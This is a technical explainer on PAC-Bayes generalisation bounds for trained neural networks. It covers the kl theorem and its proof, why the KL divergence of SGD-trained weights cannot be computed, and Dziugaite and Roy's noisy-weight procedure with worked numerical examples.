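# PAC-Bayes bounds for trained neural networks: the KL divergence that cannot be computed, and how to get a bound anyway

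## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and what has to be computed

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a machine-learning model will be wrong on new data. It holds with a stated probability, and its basic form can be computed from the training data alone, without a separate test set. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions that the bound compares, called the prior and the posterior. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. For neural networks, a computed bound can serve as a risk certificate, which is a guarantee about future error that comes with the model. It can also help explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples work on new data at all. The obstacle is that nobody can compute one term of the bound for a network trained in the usual way. That term, the Kullback–Leibler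 (KL) divergence, measures how far training has moved the network from the prior, a reference distribution fixed in advance.

### Errors, weights and two distributions

Suppose we train an image classifier on n labelled images drawn independently from the same source. Its training error is the share of those images it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new image from that source wrong. We can observe only the training error, which tends to underestimate the true error because training selected the classifier for doing well on those same images. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this with choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck.

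A neural network of fixed architecture is a function determined by its weights, a vector w of d adjustable numbers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a smooth stand-in for the error, on a small random batch of training examples. After many thousands of steps it returns one weight vector, which depends on the data, the random start and the order of the batches.

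PAC-Bayes theory works with probability distributions over weight vectors instead of a single weight vector w. The prior, P, is a distribution fixed without looking at the data used to compute the bound. It need not express a belief about which weights are good; Seldin calls it an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound. The posterior, Q, is any distribution chosen after seeing the data. It can come from Bayes' rule but usually doesn't. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes such posteriors as arising from optimising the bound itself.

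A posterior Q defines a stochastic network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. The training error of Q is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and its true error is the average of their true errors. The theorem below concerns these averages, so it gives no direct guarantee for any one fixed network.

### The theorem and its proof

Two divergences appear in the theorem. KL(Q‖P), with capitals, compares the two distributions over weights. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is zero when Q equals P, it grows as Q concentrates on regions to which P gave little probability, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P put none. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The binary kl, in small letters, is the same quantity for two coin flips, one with probability a of heads and one with probability b:

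kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)).

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem goes back to John Langford and Matthias Seeger in 2001. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gave it the slightly sharper form that is now standard. Take any prior P and any failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

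The order of the quantifiers is the most important part of the statement. P is fixed before the data are seen, and the inequality then holds for all Q at once, so one can use the data to search through any number of posteriors, by any method, without adding a penalty for the search. The penalty for a posterior is its KL divergence from P. Seldin compares this to a restaurant where customers pay at the exit for the dishes they took; older bounds, whose penalty depends on the richness of the whole class of models, are like a buffet with a fee at the door.

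Choosing P "before the data" only means that P must not depend on the data, so P can be random. Many authors centre P on the random weights from which training starts. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, explain that this is allowed because those weights are drawn independently of the data.

The proof takes two steps. For a single network w, let f(w) be n times the binary kl between its training error and its true error, so that f is large for networks whose training error is misleading. The change-of-measure inequality, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general, holds for any function f:

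average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(f) under P).

This follows from writing f as ln(Q/P) + ln(exp(f)·P/Q) and averaging under Q. The first part becomes the KL divergence. In the second part, moving the average inside the logarithm can only increase the result (Jensen's inequality), and the factor P/Q turns an average under Q into one under P. Because the binary kl is convex, the left-hand side is at least n times the binary kl between the average errors of Q, which is the quantity in the theorem. The right-hand side is useful because Q enters only through the KL divergence, while the last term involves P alone.

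That last term is still random, since it depends on the training set. Let Z be the average of exp(f) under P. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random number exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ, so it remains to bound the mean of Z over training sets. Because P is independent of the data, we can swap the two averages, fixing w first and then averaging over training sets. For a fixed w, the training error behaves like the share of heads in n independent coin flips, and Maurer proved that the mean of exp(f) is then at most 2√n, whatever the bias of the coin. (That proof needs n of at least 8; Seldin checks the smaller cases directly.) So with probability at least 1−δ, Z is at most 2√n/δ, and taking the logarithm gives the theorem. If P depended on the data, the swap would fail, because the training examples would no longer behave like independent coin flips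 for a network drawn from P.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof. Maurer also showed that the mean is at least √n when the errors are Bernoulli variables, so this method of proof cannot improve much on the term ln(2√n/δ).

### From the inequality to a number

The theorem limits the true error only implicitly, since the true error sits inside the binary kl. Call the right-hand side c and the training error a. For b above a, kl(a‖b) increases with b, so one holds a fixed and raises b until the divergence reaches c. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) spells out the logic: a true error further away would make the divergence exceed the limit that the theorem guarantees. The result is the inverse of the binary kl,

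kl⁻¹(a, c) = the largest b between 0 and 1 with kl(a‖b) ≤ c,

and it is the bound on the true error. No closed formula for it is known, but a binary search finds it in a moment.

Papers often print a simpler version. Pinsker's inequality, 2(a−b)² ≤ kl(a‖b), turns the theorem into

true error of Q ≤ a + √(c/2).

This is correct but loose when the training error is near zero, as it usually is for trained networks. At a = 0 the exact inverse has a formula, 1 − exp(−c), which is roughly c when c is small. With c = 0.01, the exact bound is just under 0.01 and the square-root form gives 0.071, seven times as much. The square-root form is looser because a coin with a small chance of heads fluctuates much less than a fair coin, and Pinsker's inequality treats every coin as if it were nearly fair. At zero training error and a fixed KL divergence, doubling n roughly halves the exact bound, while halving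 the square-root form takes four times the data.

Other closed formulas exist, and the best one depends on c. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares several and adds a new one, a + c + √(2ac), which always improves on the earlier a + 2c + √(2ac). The table gives the values of these formulas for n = 55,000, a training error of 0.028 and δ = 0.025. The sample size, the training error and the middle KL value come from an experiment on handwritten digits in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017).

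| Form of the bound | KL = 500 | KL = 5,144 | KL = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse of the binary kl | 0.057 | 0.161 | 0.380 |
| a + √(c/2) | 0.096 | 0.244 | 0.455 |
| a + c + √(2ac) | 0.060 | 0.194 | 0.535 |
| a + 2c + √(2ac) | 0.069 | 0.288 | 0.898 |

For small KL, the new formula almost matches the exact inverse, while the square root is far off. For large KL, the square root is closer. For a final reported figure, it is better to invert the binary kl numerically. The closed forms are useful during training, where an optimiser needs a convenient gradient.

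The kl theorem is one of several PAC-Bayes bounds. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) uses the same two-step proof with any convex function in place of the binary kl, and each function gives another bound. The choice can slightly affect how tight the bound is. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compared the kl bound with several others on language models that oversee other models, and found that a generalised form of a bound by Olivier Catoni was the tightest. All the PAC-Bayes bounds in that comparison still need a KL divergence.

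### The three inputs

To obtain a number one needs the training error of Q, the confidence term ln(2√n/δ), and KL(Q‖P).

The training error of Q is an average over infinitely many networks, so we estimate it by sampling. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 weight vectors from Q and averaged their errors. They then applied the inverse of the binary kl a second time, to allow for the finite number of draws, and added this step's failure probability of 0.01 to that of the main bound. The sampling takes computing time, but the correction raised the estimate by only 0.001 to 0.002.

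The confidence term is small compared with a KL divergence in the thousands. With n = 55,000 and δ = 0.025 it is 9.8 nats, and lowering the failure probability δ to one in a million adds only another 10 nats.

The KL divergence is the hard one. Sampling from Q does not suffice, because the definition asks for the density of Q at each sampled point, and for most ways of producing weights nobody has a formula for that density. (For Gibbs posteriors, which reweight the prior towards low training loss, the formula contains an unknown constant.) The convenient exception is the Gaussian. Let the prior for one weight have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let the posterior for it have mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

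KL = ½ [ s²/σ² + (μ−m)²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ].

If every weight has its own independent Gaussian in both P and Q (a "diagonal covariance"), the KL divergence for the whole network is the sum of this expression over all d weights.

Suppose a weight has prior mean 0 and prior standard deviation 0.1, and training moves its mean to 0.1, one prior standard deviation away, but leaves the noise at 0.1. The variance terms cancel, and the weight's KL divergence is ½ × 1 = 0.5 nats. If training also halves the noise to 0.05, the bracket becomes 0.25 + 1 − 1 + 1.386 = 1.636, and the KL divergence rises to 0.82 nats. At a noise of 0.001 it is 4.6 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 nats, so a weight with no noise would have an infinite KL divergence. Keeping the KL divergence small therefore requires a network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights.

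### How much KL divergence a bound can bear

Running the calculation backwards gives a budget. Keep n = 55,000 and a training error of 0.028, and ask how large the KL divergence may be if the bound is to stay below 0.5, the error of a coin toss on a two-class problem. The binary kl between 0.028 and 0.5 is

0.028 ln(0.056) + 0.972 ln(1.944) = 0.565.

Multiplying by n gives about 31,100 nats, and subtracting the 9.8 nats of the confidence term leaves the budget at about 31,000 to the nearest thousand. (The square-root form would allow only about 24,500.)

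The network behind the table's middle column has about 471,000 weights, small by present standards, yet the budget allows only 0.066 nats per weight. If every weight moved by one prior standard deviation, the total would be about 235,000 nats, more than seven times the budget. The average weight can move by about 0.36 of a prior standard deviation if the noise is unchanged, or the noise can shrink by about a quarter if the means stay where they are. Only the sum counts, so some weights can move a long way if most of the others stay close to the prior in both mean and spread. The budget grows with the number of examples, so adding weights without adding examples leaves less of it for each weight.

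A bound that exceeds its budget is on its way to becoming vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing beyond what is trivially true, such as an error of at most 1. The exact inverse never quite reaches 1 as long as the training error is below 1, but it can still give a useless bound. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, where no method can beat guessing, and got a KL divergence of 201,131 nats. The square-root penalty is then 1.35, which makes the bound vacuous. The exact inverse gives 0.989, which is formally below 1 but has no practical value.

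In practice, the sensible threshold is therefore the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes and 0.9 for ten. García-Pérez and colleagues, who worked with ten classes of small photographs, report bounds above 0.9 as "> 0.9" and count them as vacuous. In several of those failures, the KL divergence was zero because the optimiser had left Q at the prior, where the network does no better than guessing.

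## Why the KL divergence cannot be computed for weights trained by SGD

The digit classifier of the previous section, with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, has a budget of about 31,000 nats. Nobody can tell whether ordinary training stays within this budget. The first difficulty is choosing which distribution to use as Q.

### The SGD distribution

The SGD distribution is the distribution of final weight vectors over repeated training runs on the same data, each with new random initial weights and a new batch order. It would be the ideal posterior, because the bound would then apply, on average over training runs, to networks as people already train them.

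Someone who has trained a single network might prefer a simpler Q, one that puts all its probability on that network's weight vector. This fails at once. A continuous prior such as a Gaussian gives every single point probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. (Priors on a discrete set of weight vectors avoid the infinity, and bounds based on compressing the network use them.)

If we fix the initial weights, perhaps at the prior's centre, and let only the batch order vary, the KL divergence is still infinite. The images can be ordered in 55,000! ways in each pass through the data, so there are finitely many orders over any number of passes. Each order leads to exactly one final weight vector, so Q puts all its probability on finitely many points. A continuous prior gives those points a total probability of zero.

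With random initial weights from a continuous distribution, Q may have a density. For a fixed batch order, training is a deterministic map from the starting weights to the final weights. If that map is smooth and does not flatten any region of weight space, the usual change-of-variables rule gives

density of Q at w = average over batch orders of the sum, over all starting points w₀ that end at w, of p₀(w₀) / |det J(w₀)|,

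where p₀ is the density of the initial weights and J is the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. The condition can fail. If a network had a single weight and a quadratic loss, and the step size happened to equal one over the curvature, the first step would send every starting point to the minimum, and Q would be a point mass after all.

Even where the density exists, the formula is impractical to compute. It averages over all batch orders, and for each order one would have to find every starting point that leads to w. For the digit classifier, J also has about 220 billion entries. (Following the density along a single run is more manageable, and a later section covers it.) Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) met the same obstacle in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* when they looked for the best possible prior. They knew of no description of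 the distribution of SGD-trained weights that would let them compute a bound with that prior, so they had to approximate.

The remaining option is sampling, but each sample requires a complete training run. For *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained 1,000 networks independently for each setting. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one run took about three hours on a V100 graphics processor, so the thousand samples took about 3,000 GPU hours. The network, ResNet-18, has roughly eleven million weights, and a thousand samples span at most a thousand-dimensional subspace of that eleven-million-dimensional space.

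### What samples can and cannot certify

Suppose, though, that someone has paid for N training runs and wants to compute from them a number U that is at least KL(Q‖P) with probability 95%, whatever Q may be. No useful U exists, and the reason is short. Take any Q with a finite KL divergence, and build Q′ by moving a share 1/(10N) of the probability onto one particular weight vector. KL(Q′‖P) is infinite. The chance that none of N samples from Q′ lands on that vector is

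(1 − 1/(10N))^N,

which is at least 0.9 and close to 0.905 when N is large. When none does, the samples have exactly the distribution of N samples from Q. Since U must be infinite at least 95% of the time under Q′, it must also be infinite at least 94% of the time under the harmless Q.

The point mass is artificial and could be ruled out by assumption, but a milder version of the difficulty would remain. Suppose Q is the prior, and let Q″ be an equal mixture of five million narrow Gaussians, each centred on a weight vector drawn from the prior and with a standard deviation one thousandth of the prior's. Among 1,000 samples from Q″, the chance that any two come from the same Gaussian is only about 10%. If none do, the samples look just like 1,000 draws from a very slightly blurred prior. The KL divergence of the blurred prior is practically zero, while that of Q″, for a network with 471,000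 weights, is about three million nats. We could not tell the two apart from a thousand training runs. Q″ is also less far-fetched than it may look, because with a fixed initialisation the SGD distribution consists of separate points.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved general limits of this kind in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The KL divergence equals the average of −ln P under Q minus the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out Q is. The average is easy to estimate from samples because P has a formula, so an upper bound on the KL divergence requires a lower bound on the entropy. For discrete distributions, McAllester and Stratos consider lower bounds that use only the pattern of repeats among N samples and that hold with confidence 1−δ for every distribution. For any k ≥ 2 and N ≥ 50, such a bound is at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 −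 δ − 1.01/k. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, this limit is about 17 nats.

Suppose the digit classifier stores each weight as a 32-bit number and the prior is uniform over all possible values. The KL divergence is then about 10.4 million nats minus the entropy of Q, and with a thousand training runs one could certify a reduction of only 17 nats.

Many practical estimators rearrange the change-of-measure inequality into a lower bound on the KL divergence and search for the function f that makes it largest. A risk certificate needs an upper bound instead. Guaranteed lower bounds are also weak. McAllester and Stratos show that, even with complete knowledge of the first distribution, no guaranteed lower bound computed from N samples of the second can exceed ln N, except with a small probability. For a million samples, this limit is about 14 nats. The theorem does not apply directly to a PAC-Bayes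 bound, where the roles are reversed because P has a formula and Q does not, but it suggests caution about any sample-based KL divergence in the thousands that is reported as if it were guaranteed. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier theorem, according to which a moderate number of samples was enough for accurate estimates.

Statisticians have long known of this sort of asymmetry. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives the example of counting the peaks of an unknown density. Data can show with 95% confidence that the density has at least three peaks, but in general they can't provide a matching upper limit, because a further peak may be too small to have shown up.

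All these arguments concern procedures that must work for every Q, so they need not apply if we make an assumption about Q. The assumption that gives the most convenient formula for the KL divergence is that the weights are independent and Gaussian.

### Are trained weights independent?

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, ran an experiment often cited on this question. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and took the weights at iteration 500 or 2,000, a little over one or five passes through the data. They then shuffled the weights across the whole network, within each layer or within each convolutional filter, and continued training. Shuffling keeps the same values but changes which connection has which value. If a layer's weights were independent draws from one distribution, the shuffled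 layer would be as typical a draw as the original. The experiment used sparse sub-networks, in which most weights had been set to zero, because damage is easier to see in them than in the full network.

At both iterations, shuffling the weights across the network or within layers left the sub-networks no better than restarting training from the original initial weights. Shuffling within filters did slightly less harm, but it also changed the weights less. At iteration 500, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.092, compared with 0.143 for shuffling within layers and 0.144 across the network. Part of the harm may therefore come from the size of the change alone. Across all the perturbations Frankle and colleagues compared, including Gaussian noise, size correlated with final accuracy at −0.67 for iteration 500 and −0.73 for iteration 2,000. Size did not explain all of the harm, since some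 fairly small changes did a lot of damage.

The experiment tests whether the weights are both independent and identically distributed, so independent weights with different means would also fail it. For example, the diagonal Gaussian posteriors of the previous section would fail because shuffling their means would ruin the network.

The symmetry between hidden units closes most of this gap. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Random initialisation and SGD also treat the two units alike, so the SGD distribution gives the same density to every relabelling of the units. Laurent and colleagues state this formally (for the Bayesian posterior, although they sample independently trained networks) and conclude that all weights within a layer have the same one-weight distribution. If the weights were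 also independent, shuffling them within the layer would not harm the network. It does, so the weights depend on each other. This argument is not fully rigorous for ResNet-20, because the nine positions inside a 3×3 filter are not interchangeable and because, in any network, the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings.

With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the last-layer weights from any one hidden unit to the classes always add up to zero, so plain SGD without weight decay never changes the sum of those weights. From run to run, the sum therefore varies only as much as it did at initialization. If training makes the individual weights vary more than they did at initialization, they must on average be negatively correlated.

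In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 ten times and found that neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter also tend to be correlated, more strongly in the later layers. They found no correlation between channels, but note that their method could not have detected any, because channels are interchangeable. A toy case shows how covariances can miss most of the dependence between weights. Suppose that a layer has 100 units whose outgoing weights are always the same 100 different numbers, in a random order that changes from run to run. Any two of these weights have a correlation of only about −0.01, but any 99 of them determine the hundredth exactly.

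The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, and for a large matrix with independent, identically distributed entries they follow a curve called the Marchenko–Pastur law. The query matrices, part of the attention mechanism, had clear outliers in all three models, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the law. Closeness to the curve does not prove that the entries are independent, and since each model is a single training run, departures from the curve could come from unequal variances rather than dependence.

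### Are they Gaussian?

The distribution of individual weights is often not quite Gaussian. Fortuin and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one on handwritten digits and found more very large and very small weights than a Gaussian would produce. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted better. In ResNet-20, the early layers had heavy tails, while the later layers were close to Gaussian.

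The joint distribution is further from Gaussian because the network's units are interchangeable. A Gaussian has one peak, whereas every peak of the SGD distribution has a copy for each relabelling of the units. Laurent and colleagues compared several standard approximations with their 1,000 independently trained networks, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between sets of samples. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, four methods that describe the surroundings of one trained network were at distances between 4.5 and 9.0. All four improved when they were applied around ten independently trained networks and pooled, with distances between 0.6 and 6.1. The improvement remained after Laurent and colleagues removed the symmetries, so relabelling does not fully explain it. These distances show a poor fit, but they cannot be converted into nats, so the effect on a bound is unknown.

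Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, are more encouraging about Gaussians. They trained a tiny digit classifier, with three hidden layers of ten units, 1,000 times, using the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD. For each 10×10 weight matrix they computed 13 averages that do not depend on the order of the units, such as the sum of the squared weights. Before training, the averages were about one standard error from their values for independent Gaussian weights. After training they were 64 standard errors away on average, and the gap grew from the first of the three matrices to the last. Much of the gap came from growth in the weights, since the sum of squares moved most. But growth alone does not explain why nine of the hundred directions in the last matrix had only about half the variance of the others.

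Hirst and Ramgoolam then fitted a Gaussian with correlations, described by 13 parameters, and used it to predict 39 averages of third and fourth powers. After training, all the predictions were well within one standard deviation of the observed values, and they conclude that the correlated Gaussian is a good model. This second test is much more lenient than the first because it measures the error against the variation between single runs, which with 1,000 runs is about 32 times the standard error. A prediction that misses by a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore off by about three standard errors. The approximation may be fine for low-order averages, but a KL divergence depends on the whole density, and small errors in the density add up over hundreds of thousands of weights.

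### Leaving out dependence or shape makes the bound too small

An approximation would do little harm if it erred on the safe side. Unfortunately the usual ones err on the other. Let g be any density that stands in for Q. Since ln(Q/P) = ln(g/P) + ln(Q/g), averaging under Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of ln(g/P) + KL(Q‖g).

The last term is the part nobody can compute. It is never negative, so reporting only the first term gives a KL divergence that is too small and therefore an error bound that is too low.

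Two choices of g matter most in practice. Suppose first that the prior treats the weights as independent, and let g be the product of Q's own one-weight distributions. The first term is then the sum of the one-weight KL divergences:

KL(Q‖P) = total correlation of Q + sum over weights of KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ).

The total correlation is the KL divergence between Q and the product of the marginal distributions of its individual weights. It is zero only if the weights are independent.

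If the prior is Gaussian, let g be G, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as Q. The logarithm of G/P is a quadratic function of the weights, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance and comes out the same under Q as under G. Hence

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖G) + KL(G‖P).

Here the missing part, KL(Q‖G), is whatever the shape of Q has that a Gaussian lacks.

The missing parts can be very large. Two Gaussian weights with correlation ρ have a total correlation of −½ ln(1−ρ²), which is 0.83 nats for ρ = 0.9. If the digit classifier's weights formed 235,000 such pairs, and each weight by itself had exactly its prior distribution, the one-weight KL divergences would all be zero. Ignoring dependence would then give a KL divergence of zero and, with a training error of 0.028, a bound of 0.031. The true KL divergence would be about 195,000 nats, and the correct bound 0.977. Even a correlation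 of 0.48 in each pair would use up the whole budget of 31,000 nats.

The shape of the weight distribution also matters. If the weights were independent and each followed a Laplace distribution, replacing these distributions with Gaussians of the same variance would leave out 0.072 nats per weight. Over 471,000 weights, that is about 34,000 nats, again more than the budget.

G is also hard to estimate from training runs. A covariance matrix computed from 1,000 runs captures variation in at most 999 directions, so a Gaussian fitted to it has zero variance in all the others and an infinite KL divergence from the prior. People therefore simplify the covariance, usually by assuming that the weights are independent, which sets the total correlation to zero.

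One simplification overestimates the KL divergence. If the prior treats the hidden units alike, describing only one of the relabelled copies of Q makes the KL divergence too large by at most the logarithm of the number of copies, which is about 3,240 nats for a layer of 600 units. This error is small next to the ones above, and it leaves the bound valid. An underestimate still has one use, which is to rule out a choice of prior and posterior. If KL(G‖P) for the true mean and covariance already exceeds the budget, the real KL divergence does too, and that choice cannot give a useful bound.

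### The two ways round the problem

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, put the problem concisely in an appendix, where they compare their own, quite different kind of bound with PAC-Bayes. For networks trained in the usual way, they write, one cannot compute a PAC-Bayes bound exactly, because the KL divergence has a closed formula only for very specific distributions, such as independent Gaussian or Cauchy weights, and usual training does not produce those. (For the lack of independence they cite the shuffling experiment, which supports that conclusion only with the help of the symmetry argument.)

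In 2023, Gonon and colleagues knew of only two ways around this problem to get a nonvacuous bound. One is to test the network on held-out data. The other, introduced by Dziugaite and Roy, is to change the training so that the weights follow independent Gaussians by construction and the optimiser adjusts their means and variances. The KL divergence then has an exact formula, but the guarantee applies to the network with these random weights, which performs worse in practice than one trained as usual.

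The alternative is to train as usual, approximate the bound, and try to determine how large the error is. Gonon and colleagues give the example of a 2020 paper by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis, which replaces the trained network with a Gaussian process. They object that such approximations often assume a distribution that trained weights do not have, and that this one needs at least n² operations for n images, or about three billion for 55,000. They also find it unclear how large the error is for a network trained by SGD. This last objection seems the most serious, because an unknown error that tends to make the bound too small can make a certificate false.

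## Training a network with Gaussian noise in its weights to obtain a bound

If the distribution of SGD-trained weights has no usable formula, we can choose a distribution that does and train that instead. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy did this for networks with up to 43 times as many weights as training images and obtained, as far as they knew, the first nonvacuous bounds for such networks. They trained a network with SGD and added independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Then they adjusted the means and noise levels of the weights to make the bound small.

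### Earlier work with noisy weights

Both halves of the method are older. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave each weight its own Gaussian and adjusted the means and variances to keep both the squared error and the KL divergence from a prior small. They interpreted the KL divergence as the expected length of a message that sends a noisy weight to a receiver who already knows the prior. The message can be shorter when the weight's exact value doesn't matter. They tried this on 105 molecules with a network of 521 weights. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean, compared with 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty. Hinton and van Camp did not compute an error bound. They also fitted the prior to the training data, which a PAC-Bayes bound allows only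 if the bound is made larger to account for it.

In 2001, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, added noise to a network after training and computed a PAC-Bayes bound for the result. For each weight, they held the others fixed and searched for the noise variance at which the training error rose by a set amount, such as 1% or 5%. Adding noise to all the weights at once raised the error too much, so they scaled all the variances down by a common factor until the error rose by only the set amount. Their networks had two hidden units and were trained on only 100 or 200 examples. The bounds were still nonvacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than a leading bound for the network without noise.

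This sensitivity analysis does not scale. Dziugaite and Roy explain that in a heavily overparameterised network, a single weight often has almost no effect on the training error. Tested one at a time, nearly every weight would tolerate enormous noise, which is little help in dividing the noise among hundreds of thousands of weights. Dziugaite and Roy therefore adjusted all the variances together by gradient descent.

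### The procedure

The data were the 55,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers. In the notation used so far, the procedure is:

1. Draw initial weights w₀ at random, from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04 cut off at two standard deviations, and keep a copy. Train the network with SGD for 20 passes through the data.
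2. Let Q be a Gaussian with a separate mean μ and standard deviation s for every weight. Start the means at the SGD weights and the variances s² at the absolute values of those weights.
3. Let P be a Gaussian centred on w₀ with one variance σ² for all weights, taken from the grid σ² = 0.1 × exp(−j/100) with j = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Minimise (surrogate loss of Q) + √(B/2) over all the means, all the noise levels and σ², where B = [KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln j + ln(π²n/(6δ))] / (n−1). During this step, treat σ² as continuous, with j = 100 ln(0.1/σ²).
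5. Round σ² to the neighbouring grid value that gives the better bound.
6. Draw 150,000 weight vectors from Q and average their classification errors on the training set. Apply the inverse of the binary kl, with ln(2/0.01)/150,000 as its second argument, to get an upper limit a on the training error of Q.
7. Report kl⁻¹(a, B) as the bound on the true error of Q.

In step 4, the average loss over all noisy networks cannot be computed exactly, so each iteration estimates it from a single noisy network. The iteration draws a standard Gaussian number ξ for every weight, sets the weight to μ + sξ, and computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to that weight by ordinary backpropagation. The loss contributes g to the gradient for the mean and gξ to the gradient for the standard deviation, and both are correct on average over the draws. The complexity term has a formula, so it needs no sampling.

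The surrogate is the logistic loss divided by ln 2. It is never smaller than the classification error and, unlike that error, has a useful gradient. Dziugaite and Roy minimised the square-root form of the bound for a similar reason. The KL divergence of the smallest single-layer network is roughly two million nats at the starting values in step 2 and σ² = e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, the value from which they began optimising the prior variance. At that point the exact inverse is practically 1 and almost flat, while the square root still slopes downwards.

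Step 3 uses a grid because the theorem requires a prior fixed in advance, and nobody knows a good σ² in advance. The theorem is applied once for each grid value, with a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²) for the j-th. These probabilities sum to δ because the sum of 1/j² is π²/6. By the union bound, all the bounds hold with probability at least 1−δ, so one may choose among them after seeing the data. This adds a term of 2 ln j + ln(π²/6), or about 12 nats at σ² = e⁻⁶. Neighbouring grid values differ by only 1%, so rounding an optimal σ² to the grid adds at most about 3 nats for a network with 471,000 weights.

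In *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) derive a variant of the procedure from Catoni's bound and note that the starting weights can come from any training method.

### The failure probabilities and the 0.161

The final bound can fail for two reasons. The training set may be so unrepresentative that the PAC-Bayes inequality fails for some grid value, which has probability at most 0.025. The 150,000 draws may also give too low an estimate of Q's training error, which has probability at most 0.01. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035, whether or not they are independent, so the bound holds with probability at least 0.965.

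For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, Dziugaite and Roy report a KL divergence of 5,144 nats and a training error of 0.028, which already includes the correction from step 6. They do not give the final σ², but it hardly matters. At σ² = e⁻⁶, j is about 370 and 2 ln j is 11.8. The last term is ln(π² × 55,000 / 0.15) = 15.1. Hence

B = (5,144 + 11.8 + 15.1) / 54,999 = 0.0940.

It remains to find the b for which kl(0.028‖b) equals 0.0940. At b = 0.15 the divergence is 0.0834, which is too small, and at b = 0.17 it is 0.1030, which is too large. At b = 0.161 it is

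0.028 ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.839) = −0.0490 + 0.1430 = 0.0940,

so the bound is 0.161. Dziugaite and Roy used a slightly older version of the theorem than Maurer's, with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). The difference is about 5 nats, too little to change the third decimal.

Trying many learning rates or stopping times for Q requires no correction to the bound, but trying several priors does. Someone who tries ten random initialisations and reports the best bound has used ten priors and should add ln 10 = 2.3 nats. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that a search over 42 million settings would add less than 18 nats, which would not noticeably change their certificates. Similarly, if one estimates the training error of many posteriors by sampling and keeps the best, the 0.01 has to cover all of those estimates,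 unless one draws fresh samples for the chosen posterior.

### Why the prior is centred on the initial weights

Langford and Caruana centred their prior at zero. Dziugaite and Roy centred theirs at w₀, and this change probably matters more than any other detail of the procedure.

If a pixel is black in every training image, its value is always zero, so a weight attached to it has zero gradient and SGD leaves it at its initial value w₀. The weight's position then adds nothing to the KL divergence if the prior is centred at w₀, but adds w₀²/(2σ²) if the prior is centred at zero. With the initial weights of step 1 and σ² = e⁻⁶, this is 0.25 nats for an average weight, or about 118,000 nats for all 471,000 weights, while a bound below one half required a KL divergence of at most 31,000. Keeping the noise variance at e⁻⁶ and choosing the best σ² for a zero-centred prior would reduce the divergence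 only to about 95,000 nats.

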